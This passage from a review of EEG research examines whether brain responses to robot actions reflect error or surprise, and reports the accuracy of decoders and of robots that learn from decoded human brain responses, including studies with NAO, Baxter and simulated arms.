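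In *The electrocortical response to rewarding and aversive feedback*, Mulligan and Hajcak also had people make choices. Forty-one students picked one of two doors on a screen. In one version they could win 50 cents or lose 25, and in the other they could escape a shock or receive one. Good and bad outcomes were equally common, with 15 of each per version. Between 250 and 350 milliseconds after the feedback, the voltage at the top of the head averaged 17.7 microvolts for good outcomes and 13.2 for bad ones. This difference did not vary significantly between money and shocks.

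These numbers are evidence against a pure surprise account, because two equally likely outcomes are equally surprising and should produce equal responses. The experiment didn't test rare good outcomes, though, and Mulligan and Hajcak say it needs repeating with unequal probabilities.

Heydari also cites a 2015 meta-analysis of earlier recordings by Tom Sambrook and Jeremy Goslin, which supported the reinforcement-learning theory. They sorted studies by how much control participants had over the outcome, from none, to guessing, to applying a rule. The effect was largest where participants had the most control. In other work, the negative wave was smaller when outcomes did not seem to depend on participants' choices, and this reduction correlated with how involved participants said they felt.

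This difference matters because many people only watch robots. Someone who gestures to a robot and sees it do the wrong thing is somewhat like Heydari's participants. A bystander who sees a robot take a strange route resembles the passive participants in Talmi's study, whose brains showed stronger evidence of responding to something other than error. Neither experiment included a robot, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the same EEG decoder might detect different things in an operator and a bystander.

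### Two responses that overlap

Both sides could be partly right if the recordings mix several responses. When researchers compared active and passive tasks, they found that how good or bad an outcome was relative to expectation had the largest influence on the FRN when people made choices. A weaker, earlier response to the outcome's importance and unexpectedness overlapped with it in both kinds of task.

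Single-trial analyses provide similar evidence. *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* compared very surprising outcomes with very unsurprising ones, regardless of whether they were good, and found a component that peaked around 320 milliseconds after the outcome. Another component, which distinguished outcomes that were better than expected from those that were worse, peaked at almost the same time. A decoder that uses the whole period from 200 to 500 milliseconds would receive both. *Temporal dissociation of salience and prediction error responses* did separate the two in time, in an experiment with pleasant and unpleasant tastes.

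Hoy et al. had people judge a time interval, and varied whether outcomes were good, how far they departed from expectation and how likely they were. When they analysed good and bad outcomes separately, they found two overlapping responses, each of which grew with the size of the prediction error. Losses produced frontal activity in the theta band, while wins produced activity further back on the head in the slower delta band. The overlap had made one part of the brain response appear to follow the signed prediction error. If this holds for people watching robots, a decoder that uses position and frequency might be able to tell a pleasant surprise from an unpleasant one, even though each response on its own varies only with the size of the error.

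Part of the "error" response may also be a missing response to success. Heydari reports that the difference between good and bad feedback comes more from a positive wave after good feedback than from a negative wave after bad feedback. Many researchers have therefore renamed the response the reward positivity. A decoder trained on this difference could flag a robot's action as an error because it gave the person no sense of success, even if the person did not think it was wrong.

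How researchers measure the wave also affects whether it appears to mark an error or a surprise. According to *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks*, studies that average the voltage over a fixed period tend to find an effect of good and bad feedback, while those that measure from one peak to the next consistently find an effect of expectation. But *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* measured from peak to peak and found both effects. Being told "wrong" rather than "correct" had the stronger effect, accounting for 58% of the relevant variation, compared with 27% for expectation.

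The biology does not settle the dispute either. The reinforcement-learning theory is appealing largely because some dopamine neurons signal whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. But according to *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, researchers have also found dopamine neurons that respond to important events, whether good or bad, and others that show both kinds of response.

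### How the response grows with improbability

If the response depends on expectation, it should be stronger for less likely events. Bellebaum and Daum found that the FRN was larger for bad outcomes when they were less likely. The P300 in their experiment was larger for unexpected outcomes and for good ones. But in two experiments that varied the chance of negative feedback between 25% and 75%, the FRN was as large for expected negative feedback as for unexpected negative feedback, while the P300 was larger for unexpected feedback.

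Whether an outcome is unexpected depends on the person's own prediction, which can differ from the frequencies the experimenter sets. For example, someone who throws a dart badly knows it missed without feedback. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* compared feedback with the result participants predicted after acting, and found that the difference between the two affected the feedback-related negativity (FRN). In *Electrophysiological correlates of prediction formation in anticipation of reward‐ and punishment‐related feedback*, feedback that contradicted a prediction produced a larger response between 80 and 140 milliseconds after it appeared, averaging −3.7 microvolts, compared with −2.8 for feedback that confirmed the prediction. Whether the feedback was good or bad made no significant difference in that window.

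The P300 provides some of the best evidence for a graded response to surprise. *A Model-Based Approach to Trial-By-Trial P300 Amplitude Fluctuations* (Kolossa, Fingscheidt and colleagues, 2013) describes a model by Mars and colleagues that keeps a running estimate of how often each stimulus appears. The model treats a stimulus that has been rare so far as surprising, and uses that surprise to predict the size of the P300 on each trial. Kolossa and colleagues added the effects of very recent events and regular alternation, and tested the extended model in a task where people responded to one of two stimuli. The P300 can vary in this way even when the person has neither made nor seen a mistake.

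*Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* also related activity over the front and centre of the scalp to surprise, as estimated by a Bayesian model on each trial. This activity overlapped with the activity people produce when they stop a movement they have already begun. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* used a task closer to watching a robot, in which participants had to work out a goal from a partner's moves, some of which were unexpected. Between 400 and 800 milliseconds after each move, EEG power over the front of the head was higher the more surprising the move was. The unexpected moves helped the participants find the goal.

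Even a graded measure of surprise does not show what the person will expect next time. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* compares two kinds of rare event. A changepoint is a lasting change, after which people should revise their expectations, and an oddball is a one-off that they should ignore. A positive wave over the centre of the head reflected surprise in both cases. A robot that takes a new route could therefore cause the same response in someone who now expects that route every day and in someone who regards it as a glitch.

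### Consequences for a robot

A person who has watched a robot drop ten cups may respond only weakly when it drops the eleventh. Both theories predict this, but the prediction is uncertain because expected bad news produced as large a wave as unexpected bad news in some experiments. If the robot treats the lack of a response as approval, it will get the least correction for the mistakes it makes most often. A weak response can also have other causes. In studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, mental arithmetic reduced people's responses to a robot's unexpected stops, and boredom reduced their responses to its wrong turns.

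The brain response to a clumsy robot catching a falling glass is less certain. The catch might produce an error-like response if the person mainly registers that the expected crash did not happen. If the person had asked the robot to catch the glass, evidence from active tasks suggests the response would look more like a response to a reward. The later, P300-like wave should be large either way, so a decoder that relies on it is especially likely to misclassify the catch as an error.

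Experiments with robots have rarely separated error from surprise. In most of the studies Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the robot made programmed mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials, so wrong actions were also less common than correct ones. One study they describe had no programmed mistakes. People guided a robot arm through positions where its joints restrict its movement, and the researchers compared ways of handling this. Participants preferred the more predictable way, which also produced weaker ErrPs.

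To test whether a decoder detects errors or surprise, researchers could run a session in which the robot is wrong 70% of the time and participants know it. If the decoder flags correct actions more often than wrong ones, it is mainly detecting surprise. If it still flags wrong actions more often, the brain response must also depend on the person's judgement of the action, not only on how frequent the action is.

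## Decoding the brain responses of people who watch robots

A decoder classifies a person's response to a single robot action from about half a second of noisy EEG. Ehrlich and Cheng built such a decoder for people watching a small humanoid robot and compared it with one for people watching a cursor.

### A robot that looks the wrong way

Participants sat about a metre and a half from NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, which crouched in front of a computer screen. A white square appeared to the left, to the right or above the robot's head, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key as quickly as possible. NAO then turned its head towards the square or, in some trials, in one of the other two directions. The turn took 130 milliseconds. After another 200 milliseconds, a green or red frame around the square showed whether the direction had been correct.

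NAO turned the wrong way in 20% of trials in half of the blocks and 50% of those in the other half. Each participant completed 500 trials with the robot and 500 with a cursor that moved across the screen. Thirteen people took part, but the analysis covers eleven because a fault corrupted one person's data and another had taken medication. It includes about 325 correct turns and 159 wrong ones per person and excludes the few trials in which people pressed the wrong key. Ehrlich and Cheng did not publish the recordings but offered them on request.

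A left turn was correct when the square was on the left and wrong when it was elsewhere. The same movements therefore occurred in both categories, so a decoder could not tell correct turns from wrong ones just by detecting which way the head had turned.

### From the electrodes to a decision

The cap and face electrodes recorded 27 channels of brain activity and three of eye movement, a thousand times a second. A light sensor on the robot's head registered when the robot began to move. This matters because a command sent over a network can reach the motors after a varying delay, which can easily blur a response that lasts a few tenths of a second.

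A filter then kept only the frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, which removed slow drifts and the hum of the mains supply. It used samples from before and after each moment, so it works only on a stored recording. A live system can take much the same steps with a filter that needs only past samples, according to *Human-robot collaborative task planning using anticipatory brain responses* (Ehrlich, Dean-Leon and colleagues, 2023).

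The next step is to remove artifacts, which are signals that do not come from the brain. The eyeball carries a voltage, so every blink and glance shows up at the scalp, often more strongly than the response to an error. Ehrlich and Cheng used the three electrodes on the face to estimate how much of each channel's signal came from the eyes, then subtracted it. They also replaced faulty channels with values calculated from neighbouring ones.

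Another method, independent component analysis, splits the recording into separate sources, called components, so that researchers can delete those that look like signals from the eyes, muscles or heart. In *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues (2021) used caps with 64 electrodes and deleted an average of 26.5 components per recording.

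Researchers cut the cleaned signal into epochs, or segments around each action. Ehrlich and Cheng's epochs ran from half a second before NAO's head moved to a second and a half after. Within each epoch, they averaged the voltage over nine overlapping 100-millisecond windows, which together covered the period from 100 to 600 milliseconds after the head moved. Nine windows on 27 channels give 243 numbers, called features, for each trial.

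In an earlier study of the same robot task, *A neuro-based method for detecting context-dependent erroneous robot action*, Ehrlich and Cheng also tried decoding from the strength of the signal between 4 and 13 hertz. This gave an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 69.5% for voltage over time, and using both raised accuracy only to 69.7%.

The decoder's last few windows may include a response to seeing red or green, because the coloured frame appeared about 330 milliseconds after the head began to turn. Brain responses to correct and wrong turns differed most at around 263 milliseconds, before the frame appeared, so the frame cannot explain the whole effect. But the published accuracy does not separate the response to the turn from the response to the colour.

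A classifier turns the features into a decision. Ehrlich and Cheng used linear discriminant analysis, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

y = sign(w · x + b), with w = (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁)

Here x is the list of 243 features, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for correct and wrong turns. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together within each category, and b sets the threshold. A feature gets a large weight if it differs clearly between the categories and varies little within them. The formula also avoids double-counting a signal that neighbouring electrodes both pick up.

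The difficulty is that Σ₁ and Σ₂ each contain 29,646 different values, and a person provides only about 143 wrong turns for training at a time. Estimates from so few trials are unreliable. Ehrlich and Cheng therefore used shrinkage, which mixes each estimate with a much simpler one:

Σ̃ = (1 − λ)Σ + λνI

In the simpler matrix νI, every feature has the same variance ν and no two features vary together. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the mix. An algorithm chose λ using the training data.

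Other researchers have used support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest trials on either side. Neural networks such as EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG, learn features from the signal instead of relying on windows that a researcher chose.

After training the classifier on labelled trials, researchers test it on others. Ehrlich and Cheng divided each person's trials at random into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They ran the whole procedure ten times, with a new random division each time.

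Randomly dividing trials into training and test sets makes the test somewhat easy, because the test trials come from the same few minutes as the training trials and share the same electrode contacts. Testing on a later session would be harder, and training on ten participants and testing on the eleventh would be harder still. Ehrlich and Cheng trained and tested within each person, so their results describe a decoder already trained on hundreds of examples from its user.

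### What an accuracy of 69% means

The decoder classified 69.0% of the robot trials correctly, hardly more than the 67% a program would score by always answering "no error". Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 68%, compared with 50% for that program.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
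| Cursor | Cursor | 90.6% | 87.3% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 0.95 |
| Robot | Robot | 69.0% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 0.73 |
| Cursor | Robot | 68.3% | 34.9% | 86.4% | 60.7% | 0.68 |
| Robot | Cursor | 73.1% | 70.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% | 0.78 |

Plain accuracy is even more misleading when a decoder is trained on one task and used on another. Ehrlich and Cheng trained a decoder on the cursor task and tested it on the robot task. It missed nearly two thirds of the errors, but its accuracy was almost the same as that of the decoder trained on the robot task because it raised fewer false alarms. Ehrlich and Cheng do not recommend reusing a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it.

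The AUC fell much less, from 0.73 to 0.68, which suggests that the transferred decoder still ranked the trials fairly well but used the wrong threshold. A short calibration with the robot might therefore recover much of the lost sensitivity, although Ehrlich and Cheng did not test this.

Every participant's brain responses were harder to decode with the robot than with the cursor. Whether the movement was wrong explained at most 14% of the variation in voltage at the top of the head with the cursor, and at most 4% with the robot. The two average responses had similar shapes and timing, so Ehrlich and Cheng think they come from the same process in the brain. They suspect that a turning head is visually more complicated than a moving square.

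Accuracy also varied widely between participants. The decoder was right more than 75% of the time for four of the eleven and less than 65% of the time for three, one of whom was close to chance. With only a few hundred trials, a decoder that guesses can beat 50% by luck, so Ehrlich and Cheng set the threshold for better-than-chance accuracy at 53.6%, which guessing would exceed only one time in twenty.

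### Spilled juice and dropped balls

Everyday robot tasks take longer than NAO's quick head turns, and the moment of failure is less clear. Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, showed people videos of a robot arm pouring orange juice into a cup. The container was opaque, and the arm moved the same way each time. Only the amount of juice varied, so viewers couldn't tell whether the arm would spill any until the juice appeared. In a second experiment, viewers watched either NAO or a robot without human features try to pick up a ball.

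Using frequencies below 20 hertz, the decoder reached a balanced accuracy of 62% for the juice (five people) and 53% for the ball (eleven people). Participants sat in an electrically shielded room wearing caps with 128 electrodes, and sessions lasted five to seven hours. Even under these conditions, the decoder fell well short of the 80% that Welke and colleagues cite as a benchmark for practical use.

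They could not say why decoding worked better for the juice videos. Spilling may provoke a stronger emotional response than failing to lift a ball. Juice also became visible about half a second earlier in the videos where it spilled, and a decoder could use that difference without detecting any judgement about the robot. The ball videos also differed visually, but perhaps less noticeably.

In *The Role of Robot Design in Decoding Error-related Information from EEG Signals*, Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues analysed the ball task separately for each robot to test whether a robot's appearance affects how well errors can be decoded from EEG. They used a deep neural network whose first layers learn filters over time and across electrodes. The median accuracy for errors was 64.8% with the humanoid and 64.0% with the other robot, which is not a significant difference. With only 12 participants,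 the study could have missed a modest effect of appearance, but a large one is unlikely for these two robots.

The network also did better than Welke and colleagues' method, which used signal strength in separate frequency bands as its features. That choice of features may therefore explain some of the low accuracy in the earlier analysis.

The same type of network identified which robot a person was watching with 78.3% accuracy, higher than its accuracy in detecting whether the robot had failed. Linear discriminant analysis reached 68.3%. Signals from the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, contributed to the network's decisions. These results show how easily a decoder can pick up what is on the screen. Experiments like the one with NAO's head guard against this better than videos of success and failure, because the same movement is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

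### Working with a robot instead of watching it

Czeszumski and colleagues compared a robot partner with a human one in a task where both partners moved at once. The partners held opposite ends of a frame with a tablet in the middle, and tilted it to guide a virtual ball around a circular track. The software pushed the ball outwards at random moments. The researchers recruited 16 people and kept 12 in the analysis. Each of the 12 worked with another participant for two ten-minute blocks and with a two-armed robot for two more.

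Between 230 and 270 milliseconds after a push, the response over the front and centre of the head was stronger when the partner was a robot, by up to 2.8 microvolts. A smaller difference followed between 515 and 605 milliseconds. People also moved the ball faster with a human partner, at 265 degrees of the track per second compared with 159 with a robot, and strayed further from the track. Czeszumski and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for the ball's speed and position, but the correction depends on the model being right.

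The robot did not cause the pushes, and nobody had told participants about them, so people could have blamed themselves or their partner. The result is therefore more about how people monitor a shared task than about how they judge a robot's mistakes. It is also based on averages, and the study did not include a decoder. Still, it is a reason to calibrate a decoder with the robot that people will work with, because data from pairs of people doing the same task may not match data from people working with the robot.

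### Thirteen laboratory studies

Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 for studies that used error-related potentials in human-robot collaboration, leaving out those that only developed decoders. They found 13, all carried out in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%.

The lowest figure comes from only two people, who supervised a robot choosing targets for drilling. The highest comes from work in which a robot had to match its actions to people's gestures. In a game where participants guessed which object NAO had chosen, the average was 81.8%. Because the studies differ in their tasks, numbers of electrodes and proportions of errors, the range is weak evidence of which method is best.

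Seven of the studies used programmed error rates of 20% to 35%, which make a decoder look better for several reasons. The most important is that a larger share of its alarms are correct when errors are common. If only one action in twenty were wrong, about one in ten of the alarms from Ehrlich and Cheng's robot decoder would be correct, compared with about half in their experiment.

Frequent errors also make calibration quick. To collect 159 errors from a robot that makes one mistake in every hundred actions, a person would have to watch almost 16,000 actions. Programmed mistakes tend to be clear-cut and to start at a known time, and the person watching has little else to attend to.

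However, if the brain's response depends partly on surprise, rarer errors should produce stronger responses and be easier to detect one at a time. Ehrlich and Cheng could have tested this with their blocks of 20% and 50% errors, but they analysed the two kinds of block together.

### Busy and bored people

Attention also differs between the laboratory and the workplace. In the mental arithmetic study mentioned earlier, participants were also playing a game by moving the end of a robot arm, which stopped unexpectedly in 33% of trials. Responses were weaker during harder arithmetic, which Achanccaray and colleagues interpret as reduced awareness of the error.

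In the maze study, some participants became bored in the second half. Their error responses and the accompanying rise in theta power weakened. Boredom may not be the only cause, since participants had seen many wrong turns by then and may have come to expect them.

Both effects would make a decoder miss more errors than expected from its calibration. Researchers usually calibrate a decoder at the start of a session, when participants are fresh and have only one task. If participants' responses then shrink, fewer will cross the decoder's threshold.

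Experience with robots may also matter. Achanccaray and colleagues note that participants in a study of emergencies in robot assembly had never worked with robots, unlike the operators who would use such a system.

### Noise from movement and equipment

Researchers have kept most sources of noise out of these experiments. Welke and colleagues powered the equipment in their shielded room with batteries and sent data out through optical fibres. Because they showed videos, no robot motors were running near the electrodes. Ehrlich and Cheng used a real robot, but participants sat still except for their fingers.

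Even so, Czeszumski and colleagues had to exclude a pair of participants who moved too much. In the 2023 study by Ehrlich and colleagues, people sat in front of an industrial arm with a keyboard on their laps. The researchers had to reconstruct three to six channels for each person and discarded one participant's data.

Movement is especially troublesome when the robot's mistake causes it. Someone who flinches or looks twice after the mistake produces muscle and eye signals at the same time as the brain response the decoder is meant to detect. If these signals remain in the training data, the decoder may come to depend on them. It could then stop working well when the person no longer flinches, or raise a false alarm whenever they turn their head for some other reason.

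*Human in the collaborative loop* (Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways for industrial robots to sense what people are doing, and lists movement artifacts among the obstacles to using EEG for safety. Pilacinski and colleagues point out that researchers have mainly demonstrated EEG systems with passive observers, and that using them while both person and robot are moving would require better ways to record and process the signals. Achanccaray and colleagues add that a workplace system would need a wireless cap that stays firmly in place.

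### New days and new people

Ehrlich and Cheng cite work in which decoders still performed well up to 600 days after calibration when the person and task stayed the same. They also cite evidence that data from an old task can shorten calibration for a new one to just a few new examples.

Using a decoder on a new person is more difficult because people differ in head shape and in the brain signals that reach the scalp. Pilacinski and colleagues list the need for intensive individual training as a general challenge for these systems.

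People may also differ in when they decide that a robot is wrong. In *Asynchronous classification of error-related potentials in human-robot interaction*, Kim, Maurus and colleagues had a simulated robot announce which of three tools it would point to, and then sometimes point to another. The movement took about five seconds. Some viewers probably judged it by the arm's initial direction, while others may have waited for the finger to extend. The time window that worked best for training the decoder varied from person to person.

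They nevertheless used the same windows for all nine participants, but trained a separate classifier for each. Mean balanced accuracy was 91%, with individual results from 80% to 97%. This is far above the result for NAO's head turns, but each person's test contained only 54 pointing episodes, 18 of them wrong. The score also covered only two seconds of each episode, when the arm's direction was already clear, so it leaves out false alarms at other times. Kim and colleagues do not state whether they kept the test recordings out of their search for good windows. If the search included them, the result is probably somewhat too high.

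### Reading an expectation before it is violated

All of these decoders detect a person's response after the robot has done something wrong. Ehrlich and colleagues tried to detect what a person expected next while the previous action was still going on. A person and an industrial robot arm took turns moving the arm's tip along a path on a grid. In one version, the person could move it in two directions, such as up and left, and the robot in the other two. Control could pass between them whenever the path turned.

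The decoder had to predict, from the brain's response to the robot's last move before a possible handover, whether the person was about to take over or the robot was about to continue. The researchers excluded moves in which the robot had made a mistake, so that brain responses to errors would not interfere.

Across 11 people, the decoder was right 57.1% of the time, above the 54.3% that could be due to chance. It did no better than chance when the robot was about to take over from the person. It also failed in a second version of the task, where each partner controlled one area of the grid.

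The detected signal is open to interpretation. The brain response before a human takeover was larger over the front of the head at about 500 milliseconds, and Ehrlich and colleagues think this marks the moment people realise it is their turn. They also found changes over the brain's movement areas, which probably reflect preparation to press a key. They do not know whether the first response would occur if the person did not have to move afterwards, so someone who only watches a robot might not produce it.

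An error-related potential occurs only after the robot has acted, whereas an anticipatory signal could indicate what the person expects next, in this case whose turn it is, early enough for the robot to adjust. If the robot is about to move but the person expects to, the robot can wait and avoid violating that expectation. The signal is this specific only because the task allows just two possibilities. Researchers could not use it to detect that someone expected a delivery robot to use the lobby unless they had already trained a decoder to recognise that expectation.

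Pilacinski and colleagues describe a system that falls between the two. The robot announced its next action, and the decoder detected error responses to the announcement with 77.57% accuracy. By then the announcement had already violated the person's expectation, but the robot had not yet moved and could still change its plan.

A weak anticipatory signal might still be useful if a robot can collect enough of it. Ehrlich and colleagues simulated a robot learning which of four subtasks a person wanted to keep, using a decoder as unreliable as the one in their experiment. The robot chose correctly about 80% of the time after some 1,000 moves, which would take 17 minutes at one move a second. But decoding mistakes in the simulation were independent. If a real decoder kept misreading the same subtask, more moves would only reinforce the robot's error.

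## Robots that learn from live brain responses

When a decoder controls a robot, the decoder's mistakes change what the person sees next. A missed error lets a wrong movement continue, and a false alarm can turn a good movement into a bad one. Recordings of people who only watch don't show how they respond to these changes, so researchers have also run experiments in which a person's live brain response changes what the robot does, either immediately or by teaching it.

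### Correcting a reach as it happens

In the Baxter experiment, the robot's arm switched targets in mid-reach when the system detected an error response. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues tested five people but analysed data from only four, because the fifth had meditated during the task. After the arm's first sideways movement, the system collected 800 milliseconds of EEG and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to reach a decision. Each session had four blocks of 50 reaches, and the researchers retrained the decoder after every block.

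They chose the alarm threshold that gave the lowest value of this cost:

cost = √(0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²)

The weights penalize a missed error more than a false alarm. A decoder with 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity has a penalty of 0.32, while one with 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a penalty of 0.43. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues chose these weights because a missed error could injure someone or spoil a process. The weights make sense if an alarm only stops the robot, but in their task a false alarm sent the arm to the wrong target, which was as bad as missing an error.

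Baxter's first choice was correct in 70% of these reaches. When the researchers later trained and tested a decoder on each person's whole session, it was right 64% of the time, with an AUC of 0.65. At that accuracy, Baxter would have picked the correct target more often without the corrections. The live decoder was less accurate because it had only the earlier blocks to learn from. The experiment showed that a brain response can redirect an arm in about a second, but the corrections probably did not improve Baxter's choices overall.

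### When the decoder makes the mistake

If the decoder misread the person, Baxter either abandoned a correct target or continued towards a wrong one. People then produced another error response, which Salazar-Gomez and colleagues call a secondary error. To collect examples before training the decoder, they had the computer report errors to Baxter at random during the first block.

After Baxter abandoned a correct target, the average secondary response was about twice as large as the response to the arm's first movement, and its shape varied less between people. The researchers suggest that people were actively engaged and knew the robot was supposed to obey them. The response to the first movement therefore depends on what people believe about the robot's task, while the secondary response also depends on their belief that the robot can read their reactions.

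The secondary response was also easier to decode. Accuracy was 74% across all secondary errors, 87% when the first reach had been correct and 83% when it had been wrong. That last figure is only 10 points higher than a decoder trained on shuffled labels scored on the same trials (73%).

Some of the improvement may have come from what people saw. Whenever the first decoder signaled an error, the arm changed direction and the face on Baxter's screen showed embarrassment. After a correct first reach, this happened only if the decoder had made a mistake, so a second decoder could have scored well by detecting the brain's response to the visible change. Combining all the trials makes this shortcut less useful, because after a wrong first reach, the arm keeps going if the first decoder makes a mistake. A robot in use also couldn't choose between separate decoders for the two cases, because it would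 have no information about whether its first reach had been correct.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues analysed these secondary responses only after the sessions and did not use them to steer the arm. With only two targets, if the arm switched again whenever the second decoder detected an error, its final choice would be correct exactly when that decoder was correct. At 74% accuracy, the arm would end on the right target 74% of the time, slightly more often than Baxter did alone.

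### Learning what a gesture means

Switching works only when there are two options. With more, a brain response indicates that the robot chose wrongly but not what it should have done, so the robot has to learn from repeated attempts. In a 2015 experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, a robot learned to reach for a target from the brain responses of people watching it. The participants only had to know where the target was. Ehrlich and Cheng report that the responses were decoded live with about 74% accuracy across 12 people.

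In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), people took a more active part, making one of three hand gestures in front of an infrared sensor. A robot arm with six joints then moved left, right or forward, and had to learn which movement each gesture called for. Seven people used a simulated arm and were told which gesture to make. Seven people, including two from the simulation, used the real arm and chose freely among the gestures.

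Participants first watched 360 preprogrammed actions, 40 of them wrong, to provide training data for the decoder. They made no gestures during this phase, which saved time, but the decoder then had to work while people gestured to the robot. Its balanced accuracy was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one, although individual results with the real arm ranged from 73% to 98%.

The decoder examined two overlapping stretches of EEG after each action. The robot received a reward of 1 if neither contained an error response and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called LinUCB used these rewards to choose the next action. For each possible action, it estimates the reward from the current gesture and adds a bonus that shrinks as it gathers more data on that combination of gesture and action. It then picks the action with the highest total. The bonus makes the robot try unfamiliar actions.

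In a simplified version with a single gesture, the estimated reward is the sum of past rewards divided by the number of attempts plus one. After four rewarded attempts, an action's estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. A false alarm on the fifth attempt lowers it to 4/6, or about 0.67. If the robot instead tries a wrong action for the first time and the decoder misses the error, that action's estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. A missed error can therefore do more damage than a false alarm, because it rewards a mistake that the robot may then repeat.

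The real arm chose correctly in 91.9% of its 60 actions, and the simulated arm in 89.4% of its 90. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session. The real arm tended to make fewer mistakes when the decoder was more sensitive, with a strong correlation of −0.90. This supports the idea that better decoding leads to better learning, but the evidence comes from only seven participants and a few mistakes each. Five participants had a sensitivity of 100%, and the robot made 4 or 5 mistakes with each of them. The other two had sensitivities of 50% and 57%, and the robot made 6 mistakes with one and 7 with the other. Some correlation is also expected from the system's design, because failing to detect a mistake makes the robot more likely to repeat it.

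Before each session, Kim and colleagues gave the algorithm three examples of every gesture, recorded from another person, with simulated feedback that was always correct. They tested one participant without this preparation, and learning was still stable. They report no comparison with random feedback or with a robot that stopped learning after its preparation, so it is hard to tell how much of the final accuracy came from the live brain responses.

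### Starting from scratch, and misread gestures

In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) used data from eight people to examine the effect of preparing the learning algorithm beforehand. The algorithm either was first trained on a few pairs of gestures and actions with perfect feedback or started with no prior knowledge. In most sessions, a tone after about 30 of the 90 actions signaled participants to start using a fourth gesture, which was new to the robot in both conditions. An error response now gave the robot a penalty of −0.25 instead of a reward of 0.

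The robot learned successfully both with and without preparation, except with one person when it started without preparation. Preparation made learning faster, but a robot that started without it coped better with changes during the session. Participants always completed the prepared condition first, because the researchers worried that a robot making many mistakes would frustrate them. The effect of preparation therefore cannot be separated from any effect of practice or tiredness. One person was so tired after the first session without preparation that the researchers did not record another.

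The study also examined what happens when the robot misreads a gesture, which may occur because the hand drifts out of the sensor's range or closes before finishing the movement. People rarely notice this. Suppose a person gestures left, but the sensor records a gesture to the right. The robot has correctly learned what a right gesture means, so it moves right. The person sees the wrong movement, and the decoder detects their error response. This penalizes the robot for moving right after a right gesture, although it should keep that pairing.

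In this case, the person had expected the arm to go left, and the decoder correctly detected from the EEG that the arm had violated this expectation. But the robot linked the response to a gesture the person had not made. If the decoder had missed the response, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and the robot would have received a reward for the correct pairing. A more accurate EEG decoder would not solve this problem, because the robot would also need a way to recognise that it might have misread the gesture.

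### Brain responses compared with key presses

Pressing a key is a simpler way to tell a robot it is wrong. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) compared key presses with brain responses recorded through dry electrodes, which need less preparation than electrodes with gel. They note that earlier live studies, including those by Iturrate and colleagues and Schiatti and colleagues (2018), had mostly used simple tasks such as moving a cursor or reaching across a grid, or had needed the person's feedback throughout learning.

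In a simulation, a robot arm with seven joints had to carry a yellow block around a wall to a red target, choosing among six directions at each step. Three people gave feedback through an EEG cap with 20 electrodes, and three others gave it by pressing "y" or "n". Those with caps first watched 400 movements, half of them wrong, to train their decoders.

In the next stage, each person watched the arm and gave 1,000 judgements as live feedback, while a small neural network learned to predict which actions the person would approve. The arm's behaviour changed as the network learned. Another algorithm then learned the task without the person, using a reward for reaching the target. At first it used the network's suggestions to decide what to try, but the researchers gradually reduced the share of suggestions until the algorithm was acting alone.

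They scored the result by how often the arm reached the target and how direct its path was, with 1 as the best possible score. They trained ten models for each source of feedback:

| Guidance during learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, only the reward for reaching the target | 0.23 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.77 | 0.59 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Key presses from three people | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
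| Key presses from the same people, with 30% misread on purpose | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |

Vukelić and colleagues conclude that EEG feedback can speed up learning and work about as well as key presses. However, more accurate decoding did not reliably lead to higher scores. The highest EEG score came from a decoder that was barely better than chance in testing. For two of the three people who used keys, misreading nearly a third of their answers slightly improved the score.

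One explanation is that the test underestimated the weakest decoder. The researchers set aside only about 60 movements to test each decoder, so the AUC values are imprecise. Another is that much of the benefit did not depend on correct feedback. A network biased towards certain movements may lead the arm to explore more of the space than random movements would, even if the bias is partly wrong. The researchers did not test this by training the network on random feedback.

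The feedback also gave the computer little new information. The program calculated the shortest path to the target and showed the correct direction as a green arrow, and people judged whether the arm followed it. This is a reasonable way to test a decoder, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn an expectation that exists only in someone's head.

The dry electrodes themselves worked fairly well in a separate experiment with 16 people, where Vukelić and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.84 with dry electrodes and 0.91 with gel. Different people wore the two kinds of cap, so individual differences may explain some of the gap. All three decoders in the live study scored below 0.84.

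### A robot and a person adapt to each other

In all these experiments, some actions were correct from the start, and the robot had to find them. Ehrlich and Cheng asked whether error responses could also help when neither partner has the right answer. In their guessing game, a robot had to learn to show its choice, and a person had to learn to interpret the robot's signals.

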